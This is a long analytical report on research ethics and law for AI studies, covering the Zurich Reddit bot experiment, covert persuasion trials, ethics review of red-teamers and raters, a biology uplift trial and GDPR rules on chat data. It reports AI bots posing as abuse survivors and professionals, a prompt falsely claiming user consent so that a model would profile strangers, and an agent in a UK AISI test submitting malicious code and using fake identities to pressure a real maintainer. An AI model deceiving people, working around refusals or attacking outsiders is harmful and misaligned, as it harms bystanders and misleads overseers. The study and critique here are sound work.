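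Experimental economists are stricter still. Many of their laboratories ban deception, and the journal *Experimental Economics* won't publish studies that deceive participants, mostly for practical reasons. Economists pay participants according to their choices, and the payments only work as incentives if participants believe what they are told about the payments. A lie in one laboratory can also make people distrust other laboratories. Economists generally object to false statements but are more tolerant of omissions.

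*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows that research on AI influence can follow this norm. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and, after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody, decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers told everyone that the study contained no deception and that they would carry out the winner's decision. They could be this open because they were studying advice, whereas a study of covert manipulation has to conceal at least the manipulation.

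### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used semi-automated accounts to post AI-written replies there. They described the work in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

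The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

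The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account then published the winner, usually after a delay that made it look as though someone had been typing. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

Some of the comments used invented personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described the abuse in detail. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and one claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against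 a ban on paid surrogacy.

The researchers also gave false information to the AI. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt they used to have the model guess users' personal attributes. In it, they falsely claimed that the users had consented to the study and volunteered their posts for it, and told the model not to worry about "ethical implications or privacy concerns". The researchers most likely expected the model to refuse to profile strangers, or to do it less thoroughly, unless it was told they had consented.

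In the draft results, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments on the forum. Guessing the poster's personal details therefore added almost nothing. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that an AI was writing the comments.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people whose minds had changed were more or less likely to delete their posts, the rates are biased. The comparison with humans was also not randomised. The system skipped posts that needed recent knowledge and published the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes every casual commenter who replied directly to a post. A delta records what a poster said publicly at the time, and nobody checked whether the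 opinion lasted.

### What happened afterwards

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the community on 26 April 2025. The draft said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee belongs to Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, and its opinions are recommendations with no legal force. The team ignored at least the advice about the rules, and later admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and apologised.

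An American IRB has more power over the studies it oversees. It can require changes or reject a study, and university officials can't overrule a rejection. An IRB could have required the Zurich team to follow the platform's rules as a condition of approval.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the faculty's committee issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. But the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, and said that Reddit had banned the accounts.

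Within days the researchers decided not to publish, which the university said was their own choice. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. Retraction Watch had saved a copy of the draft, so people can still cite the unpublished results.

### The researchers' defence and the moderators' reply

The researchers argued that r/ChangeMyView was an ethical setting because people go there to hear arguments against their views. This is somewhat persuasive, since a poster who asks for objections to higher pay for physics teachers can judge an objection on its merits, whoever wrote it. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the invented identities. When someone says that they were abused as a teenager and don't feel traumatised, readers treat that as testimony, which is worthless if nobody lived through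 it.

The Zurich team also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that they regularly help researchers who approach them first, and that OpenAI had measured persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's data. OpenAI's method is a poor substitute, because a test on old threads can't show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind. The offer of help is a better reply, because the team could have told the moderators about the AI without telling each poster. The Decoder reports that the team apparently knew the moderators would say no, but they could still have asked.

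On harm, the researchers pointed to their manual review and said they had used only broad personal characteristics. However, The Decoder notes that their preregistered plan was for the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The moderators also accused the team of switching to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The manual review can't have been very strict, because one account posted an argument that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

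The strongest part of the defence is that the question is important. Anyone who wants to manipulate a forum with bots will do it secretly, and a trial with informed consent can't show how well that works on unsuspecting people. But Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to a harm that the researchers left out. The forum works only as long as its members trust that they are debating people, and the experiment damaged that trust for everyone there. The Common Rule would not have covered this harm well, because its conditions concern the people in the study and the harm fell on a whole community.

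### Would a review board have waived consent?

The Common Rule didn't apply to the Zurich team, and it doesn't apply to most companies that test undisclosed changes on their users. Its conditions are still a useful test of when a study may go ahead without participants' consent.

The university thought that the study posed only minimal risk. A board would have to accept almost any lie that strangers already tell online if it reasoned that the bots added no risk beyond that of daily life because Reddit users encounter liars and trolls every day. The risk was surely minimal for someone posting about teachers' pay, but it is much harder to be confident of that for someone who posted about sexual violence and received a fabricated survivor's story in reply. The team also couldn't tell who its participants were. The age options in its profiling prompt started at 18, so the model had no way to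 flag a minor.

*Practicability.* The researchers probably meet this condition for hiding the AI, because they could not have asked each poster for consent and still measured the effect of unsuspected bots. They do not meet it for inventing a rape or a career in medicine, which the research question did not require.

The identifiable-information condition may not apply, since posts on an open forum aren't private and most usernames don't reveal who someone is. But the Common Rule also counts private information that a researcher generates. That could include a guess at a user's ethnicity and politics, attached to their account, so a board could reasonably decide either way.

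The study probably fails on rights and welfare. It took away people's chance to refuse, used their own posting history to influence them, and broke rules they relied on when they joined the discussion. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said the distress in the Reddit thread was evidence of harm.

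Under the draft, the community would be told when the experiment ended, and it did find out. But a public announcement reaches only the people who happen to see it. Many posters had deleted their posts by then, and other readers of those threads may still believe what a made-up shelter worker told them.

A study has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so a board following the rule should have refused a waiver for this design. It might well have granted one for a milder version that used ordinary topics, avoided false identities and profiling, had the moderators' agreement, and sent each poster a message at the end. That version would still have included the generic condition, which earned deltas almost as often as the personalised one, though the false identities may explain some of its success.

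### Covert persuasion on people who had joined a study

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion with much less concealment. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against a participant's existing view whenever an economic policy came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

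Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. The paper concludes that ordinary persuasion experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

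The abstract doesn't describe the consent form or the debriefing. But these participants were using a chatbot the researchers had given them, so unlike the Reddit users, they could know they were talking to an AI. The researchers hid the chatbot's purpose. Eight weeks is hard to call "brief", so a design like this probably wouldn't qualify for the Common Rule's exemption and would need an IRB to alter the consent requirements. The board could seriously consider doing so, because hearing a slanted view of one economic policy carries little risk and the researchers know whom to debrief.

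The experiment is good evidence that researchers can study covert influence over a long period without experimenting on strangers, but it doesn't replace the Zurich study. The chatbot raised its arguments only when the topic came up, so some participants may have seen very few of them, and the experiment covered only one policy, which people may not care much about. The Zurich bots answered people who had asked to have their minds changed, so apart from the bots' false identities, that study was closer to the experiment's open conversation than to its covert one. Neither study isolated the effect of the false identities. A trial could do that by letting a chatbot invent a life story for itself when talking to half of the participants, all of whom had agreed to possible deception.

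### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, so a university team that builds a chatbot can be one. The Zurich experiment ended more than a year before the duty began. Switzerland is also outside the EU, although the Act can apply to foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

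Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. One exempts any system or model developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A chatbot that researchers build only for a persuasion experiment seems to qualify, so Article 50 would not require them to disclose that it is an AI. It is less clear whether a commercial chatbot qualifies when researchers instruct it to pose as a person, because its maker didn't develop it for research. The other exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it when trying out a new chatbot on the public before launch.

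Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems intended to influence how people vote. Before such a test, the provider must get a national authority to approve its plan. Participants must give informed consent after learning the aims and length of the test, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. The only exception to the consent requirement is for some law-enforcement tests, so a provider can't obtain the kind of waiver an American IRB can grant. Under the original Act, these articles also start to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems, so it is less certain when the testing rules will matter in practice.

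Few academic experiments are likely to need this consent. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial that gathers data and checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and a study that only measures persuasion doesn't check that. Arguing about teachers' pay isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. So a team that repeated the Zurich experiment from an EU country, with software built for the purpose, could plausibly argue that the AI Act doesn't require it to tell anyone about the bots. The team would still have to comply with the GDPR when it guessed users' ethnicity and politics, and it would have to persuade its ethics committee if the committee could stop the study.

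## Are red-teamers and test volunteers research subjects?

People who help test an AI system are less obviously research subjects than participants in a persuasion study. Companies pay red-teamers to try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find the faults, and raters to judge its answers. Other researchers recruit beginners to see whether a model helps them with dangerous work. Under the Common Rule, a person is a human subject only if the researcher obtains information *about* them, so someone can spend weeks talking to a model for a research project without being a subject.

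### Information about a person and information from a person

Kaushik and colleagues use that word to sort the crowdworkers (paid online workers) that machine learning relies on. A worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a text provides information from the worker, but about the text. A worker is a subject if the researchers analyse the worker's own behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers paid two groups to write questions about a passage. Both groups got 15 cents a question, and one got another 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the questions to learn how each arrangement affected the workers, so the workers in both groups were subjects.

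A person can be a research subject even when the research question is about something else. Doctors who test a treatment for high blood pressure want to learn about the treatment, but the patients are subjects because the doctors measure each patient's blood pressure. This matters for AI safety, where researchers are usually interested in the model.

The argument against counting labellers as research subjects starts from the fact that researchers often do the same work themselves. One team hired crowdworkers to highlight the phrases that justified a label, and another team did its own highlighting. Since the task is the same, Kaushik and colleagues reason, either both groups are subjects or neither is, and a researcher who highlights phrases isn't experimenting on herself. They add that if supplying information to a project made someone a subject, every member of every research team would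 be one, which they call absurd.

I think that reading of the definition is convincing, but it doesn't settle who is at risk. A researcher who labels violent text can stop whenever she likes, while a worker paid by the item for the same work loses money by stopping.

Review boards interpret the definition of human-subjects research differently. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Whittier College's board said that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University's board counted any project that interacts with people and leads to a publication. A person who rates a chatbot's answers could therefore be a research subject at Loyola but not at Whittier.

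### How often papers mention ethics review

Only about 2% of crowdworker papers mentioned review or an exemption in a count that ended in 2020. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, made a later count at two large AI conferences, covering papers that collected original data from people.

| | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers involving participants | 304 | 534 |
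| Reported independent review | 163 (54%) | 53 (10%) |
| Reported informed consent | 133 (44%) | 14 (3%) |
| Reported payment | 102 (34%) | 104 (19%) |

The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about ethics review, which may explain part of the gap, though the two conferences may also publish different kinds of study. McKee's figures aren't directly comparable with the older count, which covered only language research with crowdworkers. They do suggest that authors are more likely to report review when asked about it. They can't show how many of the papers that didn't mention review went unreviewed, or how many needed it.

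### The two-study loophole

The definition depends on what researchers do with the information, so they can avoid review by dividing up the work. Suppose one team pays workers to write thousands of questions and answers, trains a model on them, and publishes the dataset with a code in place of each worker's name. This team does not analyse anything about the workers. A second team then uses the dataset to study the workers, without contacting them or learning who they are. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the two teams may not need review, although a single team doing both would.

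Something like this has already happened, apparently without anyone trying to evade the rules. In 2019 Geva, Goldberg and Berant trained a model on published datasets to predict which worker had written a given text. They also found that models trained on some workers' examples did poorly on those of other workers. A single team could also exploit the loophole deliberately by collecting all the data under one protocol and analysing the anonymised workers under another.

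Removing names protects workers from most of what the later analysis could reveal, but the loophole leaves no check on how the first team treated them while collecting the data.

Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this gap by adding one word to the federal definition, so that it covers a researcher who "releases" information as well as one who uses, studies or analyses it. A team planning to publish a dataset that could answer questions about its workers would then need approval before collecting the data. Later users of the anonymised data would not need approval, as long as they didn't try to identify anyone. The change wouldn't affect a team that keeps its data to itself, so Kaushik and colleagues also want boards to consider a series of related studies together. They ask the federal Office for Human Research Protections to explain what "about" means in that definition.

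The one-word change would cover a lot of harmless work. Almost any dataset with worker codes can answer some question about the workers, such as who makes the most spelling mistakes. Many of those projects would probably be exempt, so researchers would usually just have to file a form and wait. Reviewing a series of studies together is harder to do well, because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions only after seeing the data. Guidance on the word "about" seems the easiest of the three to justify, since it would help even if the definition stayed the same.

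### Red-teamers

A red-teamer who attacks a model so that its makers can fix it is probably not a research subject, because the makers could do the same work themselves and the recorded attacks are mainly information about the model. Kaushik and colleagues take a similar view of a project in which Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot, then used the conversations to train safer chatbots. But Xu's team also created a scheme for sorting what people wrote by type of offensive language. Somebody could use it to work out which workers were most inclined to use a particular kind of abuse, or were best at it.

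If the researchers work that out, the red-teamers become subjects. They also become subjects if a company researches which tactics they use, why some red-teamers succeed more often, or how they feel after a week of the work. This is true even though the red-teamers' work may not have changed. Kaushik and colleagues advise researchers to go back to their review board when their questions change in this way.

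The definition of a research subject gives researchers a small reason not to ask workers whether the work upsets them. A team that has workers read and write graphic abuse all day to improve a filter may need no ethics review. If the team also gives those workers a questionnaire about whether the material upset them, it is collecting information about them and has to at least consider whether the study is exempt.

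McKee asks what protection developers owe people who review disturbing material to improve a product for a much wider population. McKee considers the oversight crowdworkers would gain a strong argument for counting them as research participants, but leaves the decision to the AI community. For people who aren't research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues would rather rely on labour law and workplace-safety rules, which exist to deal with risks at work.

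Labour law suits red-teamers with employment contracts fairly well, because the employer's duties don't depend on whether anyone publishes a paper. It is much less suited to freelancers on online platforms. Kaushik and colleagues note that workplace protections can differ between employees and independent contractors, even when the work is identical. The NeurIPS code of ethics says that data workers should get at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, but fair pay doesn't reduce their exposure to disturbing material.

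Under ethics review, a freelance red-teamer would get a description of the material before agreeing to see it and could stop without penalty, and an outsider would have asked whether the project needs to show them so much of it. Review wouldn't guarantee sick pay or counselling, because the Common Rule doesn't require researchers to treat or compensate people harmed by a study. Freelancers would benefit from both the protections of review and this kind of support, but may get neither. A company can easily provide some of this without deciding whether red-teamers are subjects, by putting the warning and the right to stop in the contract.

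### Raters

Raters are usually in the same position as labellers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested how well AI agents plan chemistry experiments and had language models grade the agents' reasoning. Two unpaid labmates with chemistry expertise scored 60 samples of reasoning to check the grades. The researchers called this a voluntary assessment of model outputs "rather than a participant study" and obtained no formal ethics review.

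That seems right under the "about whom" test, especially because the authors had scored another 30 samples themselves. A board might still have asked whether labmates found it easy to say no.

A physician survey is harder to classify. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 American physicians to choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 invented cases. The physicians spent about an hour on the survey and were not paid. The Harvard Medical School IRB determined that it was not human-subjects research.

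Yet the researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each physician gave to respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. For 11 of the 25 physicians, the weights were statistically distinguishable from equal. They then compared 12 language models against the variation among the physicians. The estimates look like information about the physicians, obtained by interacting with them, so on Kaushik and colleagues' reading the physicians should have been research subjects.

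The board may have thought of the physicians as experts supplying a standard for judging the models. That description fits eight other physicians in the same project much better. They re-labelled the cases to show which values each recommendation promoted or violated, so their labels were about the cases.

The board's decision probably made little practical difference, because the survey was low-risk and would most likely have qualified as exempt, and the researchers published the answers without names. But if a medical school's board can classify a simple survey differently from what a published analysis of the rule suggests, machine-learning researchers are unlikely to classify their own raters consistently.

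### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a stand-in for one, with and without AI help. Its participants are clearly research subjects, because the trial measures whether they succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding public example.

The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working biology laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its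 genetic sequence. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no laboratory instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

Access to AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

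The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones they tested.

An AI industry body and private foundations funded the trial, so the Common Rule may not have required a review. The researchers got one anyway from Advarra, a commercial IRB, which approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent. They received hourly pay, which they kept if they withdrew, and a bonus for finishing. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions.

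Two other bodies dealt with risks outside an IRB's main purpose. The paper credits an institutional biosafety committee, a type of body that oversees work with biological materials. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. An IRB would not have covered those publication risks, because later misuse of the results falls outside its remit.

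None of the participants handled a dangerous pathogen. The researchers used cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria, and a virus that doesn't cause disease. They also kept the tasks biologically unconnected, presumably so that participants didn't learn a complete procedure for making anything hazardous.

Any responsible team would have used substitutes for a dangerous virus even if IRBs didn't exist, so it would be a mistake to blame participant protections for the use of proxy tasks in uplift trials. Even if the participants had been perfectly safe, a trial with the real virus would have taught strangers to make a weapon, and the virus could have escaped. Research-ethics rules would also have been enough on their own to keep beginners away from the virus, since it could have infected them.

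The substitutes limit what the trial can show. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a novice could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project without further help. They also say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Still, the trial got approval to put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks with safety classifiers off, which is much more than the complaint that review boards block safety research would suggest. Paying and supervising 153 people for two months may well be a bigger obstacle for other teams.

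### Strangers whom an AI agent contacts

Some people end up in a safety test without being recruited. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

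Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, the platform involved, to notify the users the model had interacted with, and contacted other affected parties.

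UK AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), describes the targets as "real people not involved in the evaluation". It is hard to find a participant rule that covers them. The Common Rule would not normally bind a British government body, and the maintainer fits its definition of a human subject poorly. The researchers were collecting information about models. No investigator decided to contact the maintainer, and it is unclear whether a message an agent sends on its own initiative counts as communication between an investigator and a subject.

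The maintainer's refusal was information about a person, and AISI concluded from it that human vigilance had limited the damage. But noting this in an incident report is very different from running an experiment on maintainers.

From the maintainer's side, the episode was a lot like the Zurich experiment, since an AI used fake identities to change someone's mind without their consent. The main difference is that the Zurich team did this intentionally. If AISI had planned for its agent to approach the maintainer, the case for ethics review would have been obvious.

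Such contact will be harder to call unforeseen next time. Anthropic reviewed several incidents involving its models and found that Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the July test in simulation, so that no outsiders were at risk. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to leave bystanders alone.

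Researchers can't get consent from people they don't know an agent will contact, so technical limits are more useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and it now requires a justification for internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident but no longer is.

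Other rules gave the maintainer some protection. GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of service, and data-protection law probably applied to any information about identifiable people in the institute's records. But those rules don't require anyone to think about bystanders before a test starts. Biosafety committees do that for laboratory work by considering the danger to the public as well as to laboratory staff. A similar check would make sense before a team gives a capable agent access to the live internet.

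## What does the GDPR allow researchers to do with conversations?

Researchers can also study how AI affects people by analysing existing chatbot conversations, without recruiting or contacting anyone. The GDPR gives researchers more freedom than most other users of personal data to reuse these conversations, as long as the work is genuine research and they protect the people in the data. The main obstacle is the stricter protection for special category data, such as information about health or politics, which a large collection of chats almost always contains.

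The most detailed official account of these rules is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from 15 April 2026. The EDPB (2026) took comments until 25 June and had apparently not published a final version by early December. Courts and national authorities may read the law differently from the EDPB, and CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, said in its comments that interpretations still vary between countries.

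### Why conversations are harder than other data

Chatbot users bring up whatever they like, so researchers can't know in advance which messages will be sensitive, as they could with answers to a survey they wrote. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may explain that they have a career gap because they were having chemotherapy. The GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data also covers information that lets someone deduce a sensitive fact, so a question about the dose of an HIV drug can count as health data even if the user never mentions having HIV.

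When a dataset mixes sensitive and ordinary data that can't be separated, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to all of it. This is a problem for chat datasets, because a researcher can't separate out the sensitive chats without first reading all the chats or running a program over them, and both count as processing.

Users also write about partners, bosses and children, who never agreed to the chatbot's terms and don't know the conversation exists. These people have rights over the information about them too, but the company usually has no way to contact them.

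The text alone can also reveal who someone is. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. A long chat can contain dozens of details like these. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper and faster to gather such details and match them to a person.

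### Does removing names take conversations outside the GDPR?

The leading case on this arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

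In *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment and sent the dispute back to it. The Court of Justice held that a personal opinion is necessarily information about whoever expresses it, and that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify people when it collected them. The ruling concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

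Suppose a company gives a university a set of chats with codes in place of account names, and keeps the key. After *EDPS v SRB*, the chats could be anonymous for the university while remaining personal data for the company. The university would still have to show that it is not reasonably likely to identify anyone from the text, and the EDPB's draft makes this difficult:

- A contract that forbids re-identification isn't enough. It can only supplement technical protections.
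- If the university could easily hire someone able to identify people, that counts as a means available to the university.
- The dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so one recognisable user is enough to bring it under the GDPR, unless the university handles that user's data separately.
- If the university is only working on the company's behalf, what matters is whether the company can identify people.

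The draft also sets out three tests for anonymity. A dataset passes the first if it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person, the second if nobody can link its records to other data about the same person, and the third if nobody can use it to infer something about an individual that general knowledge wouldn't reveal and that could affect them. Data that pass all three are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis.

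Full conversations nearly always fail the first test, because hardly any two long chats are alike. A monthly count of chats that mention self-harm usually passes all three, unless it covers a very small group. These guidelines are a draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

### What counts as scientific research

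The GDPR's research provisions apply only if the work is genuinely scientific, whoever does it. The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding this:

- **Method:** the researchers work systematically, for example by following a research plan.
- **Ethics:** they follow the ethical standards of their field, including those on consent and oversight.
- **Openness:** others can criticise the methods and conclusions, and the researchers share the results or will do so later. They may still protect trade secrets.
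- **Independence:** qualified researchers choose the questions and methods, and are free to publish.
- **Aim:** the work is meant to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
- **Contribution:** it could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

Work that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If it doesn't meet them all, the organisation has to explain why the work should still count, and the more factors the work meets, the stronger the case.

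One of the EDPB's examples is close to AI safety. A fictional start-up, GSPM AI, forms a joint research group with a university faculty to study bias in generative AI models. The group applies for money from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results, and submits the project to the university's ethics board. After the group completes the funded work, the start-up and the faculty publish a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan advertising and share the results with nobody, which does not count as research.

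Company safety work that is never published or independently reviewed falls between these examples. It may be rigorous and, unlike the retailer's analysis, meant to protect people. But it fails the openness factor if nobody outside the company sees the results, and it may fail the independence factor if managers decide what the researchers can publish. Without independent review, it could also fall short on ethics, although the draft doesn't always require outside reviewers. The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) tells organisations to ask themselves whether their project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

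No European authority appears to have decided whether unpublished AI safety work qualifies. A company would have a reasonable case if it had the study reviewed, shared the findings with a government safety institute and delayed publication only because they could help attackers. The draft treats publication as just one way of sharing results. The case would be much weaker for a study that only helps managers decide whether to release a product, because that looks more like quality control.

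Work that doesn't qualify for the research provisions may still be legal, but the company has to follow the ordinary rules. It can avoid some of the problem by telling users from the start that it will check conversations for safety faults, which makes those checks one of the original purposes for collecting the data. This helps less with a question that nobody thought of when the company collected the chats, or with sensitive data, which requires more than a stated purpose.

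### Reusing and keeping conversations

An organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose normally has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Scientific research is presumed to be compatible, so a company that collected chats to run its service can skip this check if it wants to use them for research. The presumption also covers passing the chats to another organisation for its own research.

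Researchers still need a legal basis to use the conversations. They can often rely on the original basis if it was legitimate interest or a public-interest task. Consent is less likely to be enough, because users may have agreed only to a narrower use.

Researchers may store data for longer than others can, but they can't keep every chat just in case it proves useful. The EDPB expects them to name at least an area of research, explain how they are likely to use the data, and regularly check whether they still need it.

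### Consent and legitimate interest

Researchers who ask for consent often don't yet know exactly what they will study. The EDPB accepts broad consent to a reasonably specific area of research. "Scientific research" would be too vague, but a chatbot company could probably ask for consent to research on how chatbots affect users' mental health. Researchers who rely on broad consent should publish details of each new project and consider measures such as an oversight committee or an expiry date for the consent. With dynamic consent, researchers ask again for each project or stage. A company can combine the two by getting broad consent first and asking again when a project goes beyond what users would expect.

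Consent must also be freely given. A company can't require users to agree to unrelated research before they can use its chatbot. If users later withdraw consent, the company must stop using their data for research and delete it, unless the company has another legal basis for keeping it.

Legitimate interest avoids these difficulties, but the organisation must meet three conditions, which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies to AI models. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. And people's interests and rights must not outweigh its own interest. Under the 2026 draft, genuine research often carries significant weight in the third condition, whether or not it is commercial. Users' reasonable expectations also matter, and someone who confides in a chatbot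 may not expect a researcher to read the conversation. Public universities can't use this basis for their official tasks.

### Requests to delete data or stop using them

Researchers can refuse a deletion request only if granting it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This is easier to show for a study of twelve people than for one of a million chats, where losing one person's data will rarely matter. Deletions could still bias a large study if the people requesting them had something in common, such as having talked about suicide, but the researchers would have to show that the bias was likely to seriously impair the research.

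People can also object to the use of their data if the legal basis is legitimate interest or a public-interest task. Researchers may refuse if they strictly need the data for a task in the public interest, which can include a company's research if the company's interest coincides with the public's. They still have to consider the objector's situation, such as a rare disease that could make them recognisable even without a name.

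### Telling people about the research

The duty to inform people depends on where the researchers got the data. A company that wants to reuse its own users' chats has to tell them far enough in advance for them to object. If it no longer has their contact details, it should make a reasonable effort to find them and, if that fails, reach people indirectly, for example through a website or advertisements. It shouldn't deliberately delete contact details when it expects to use the data for research later.

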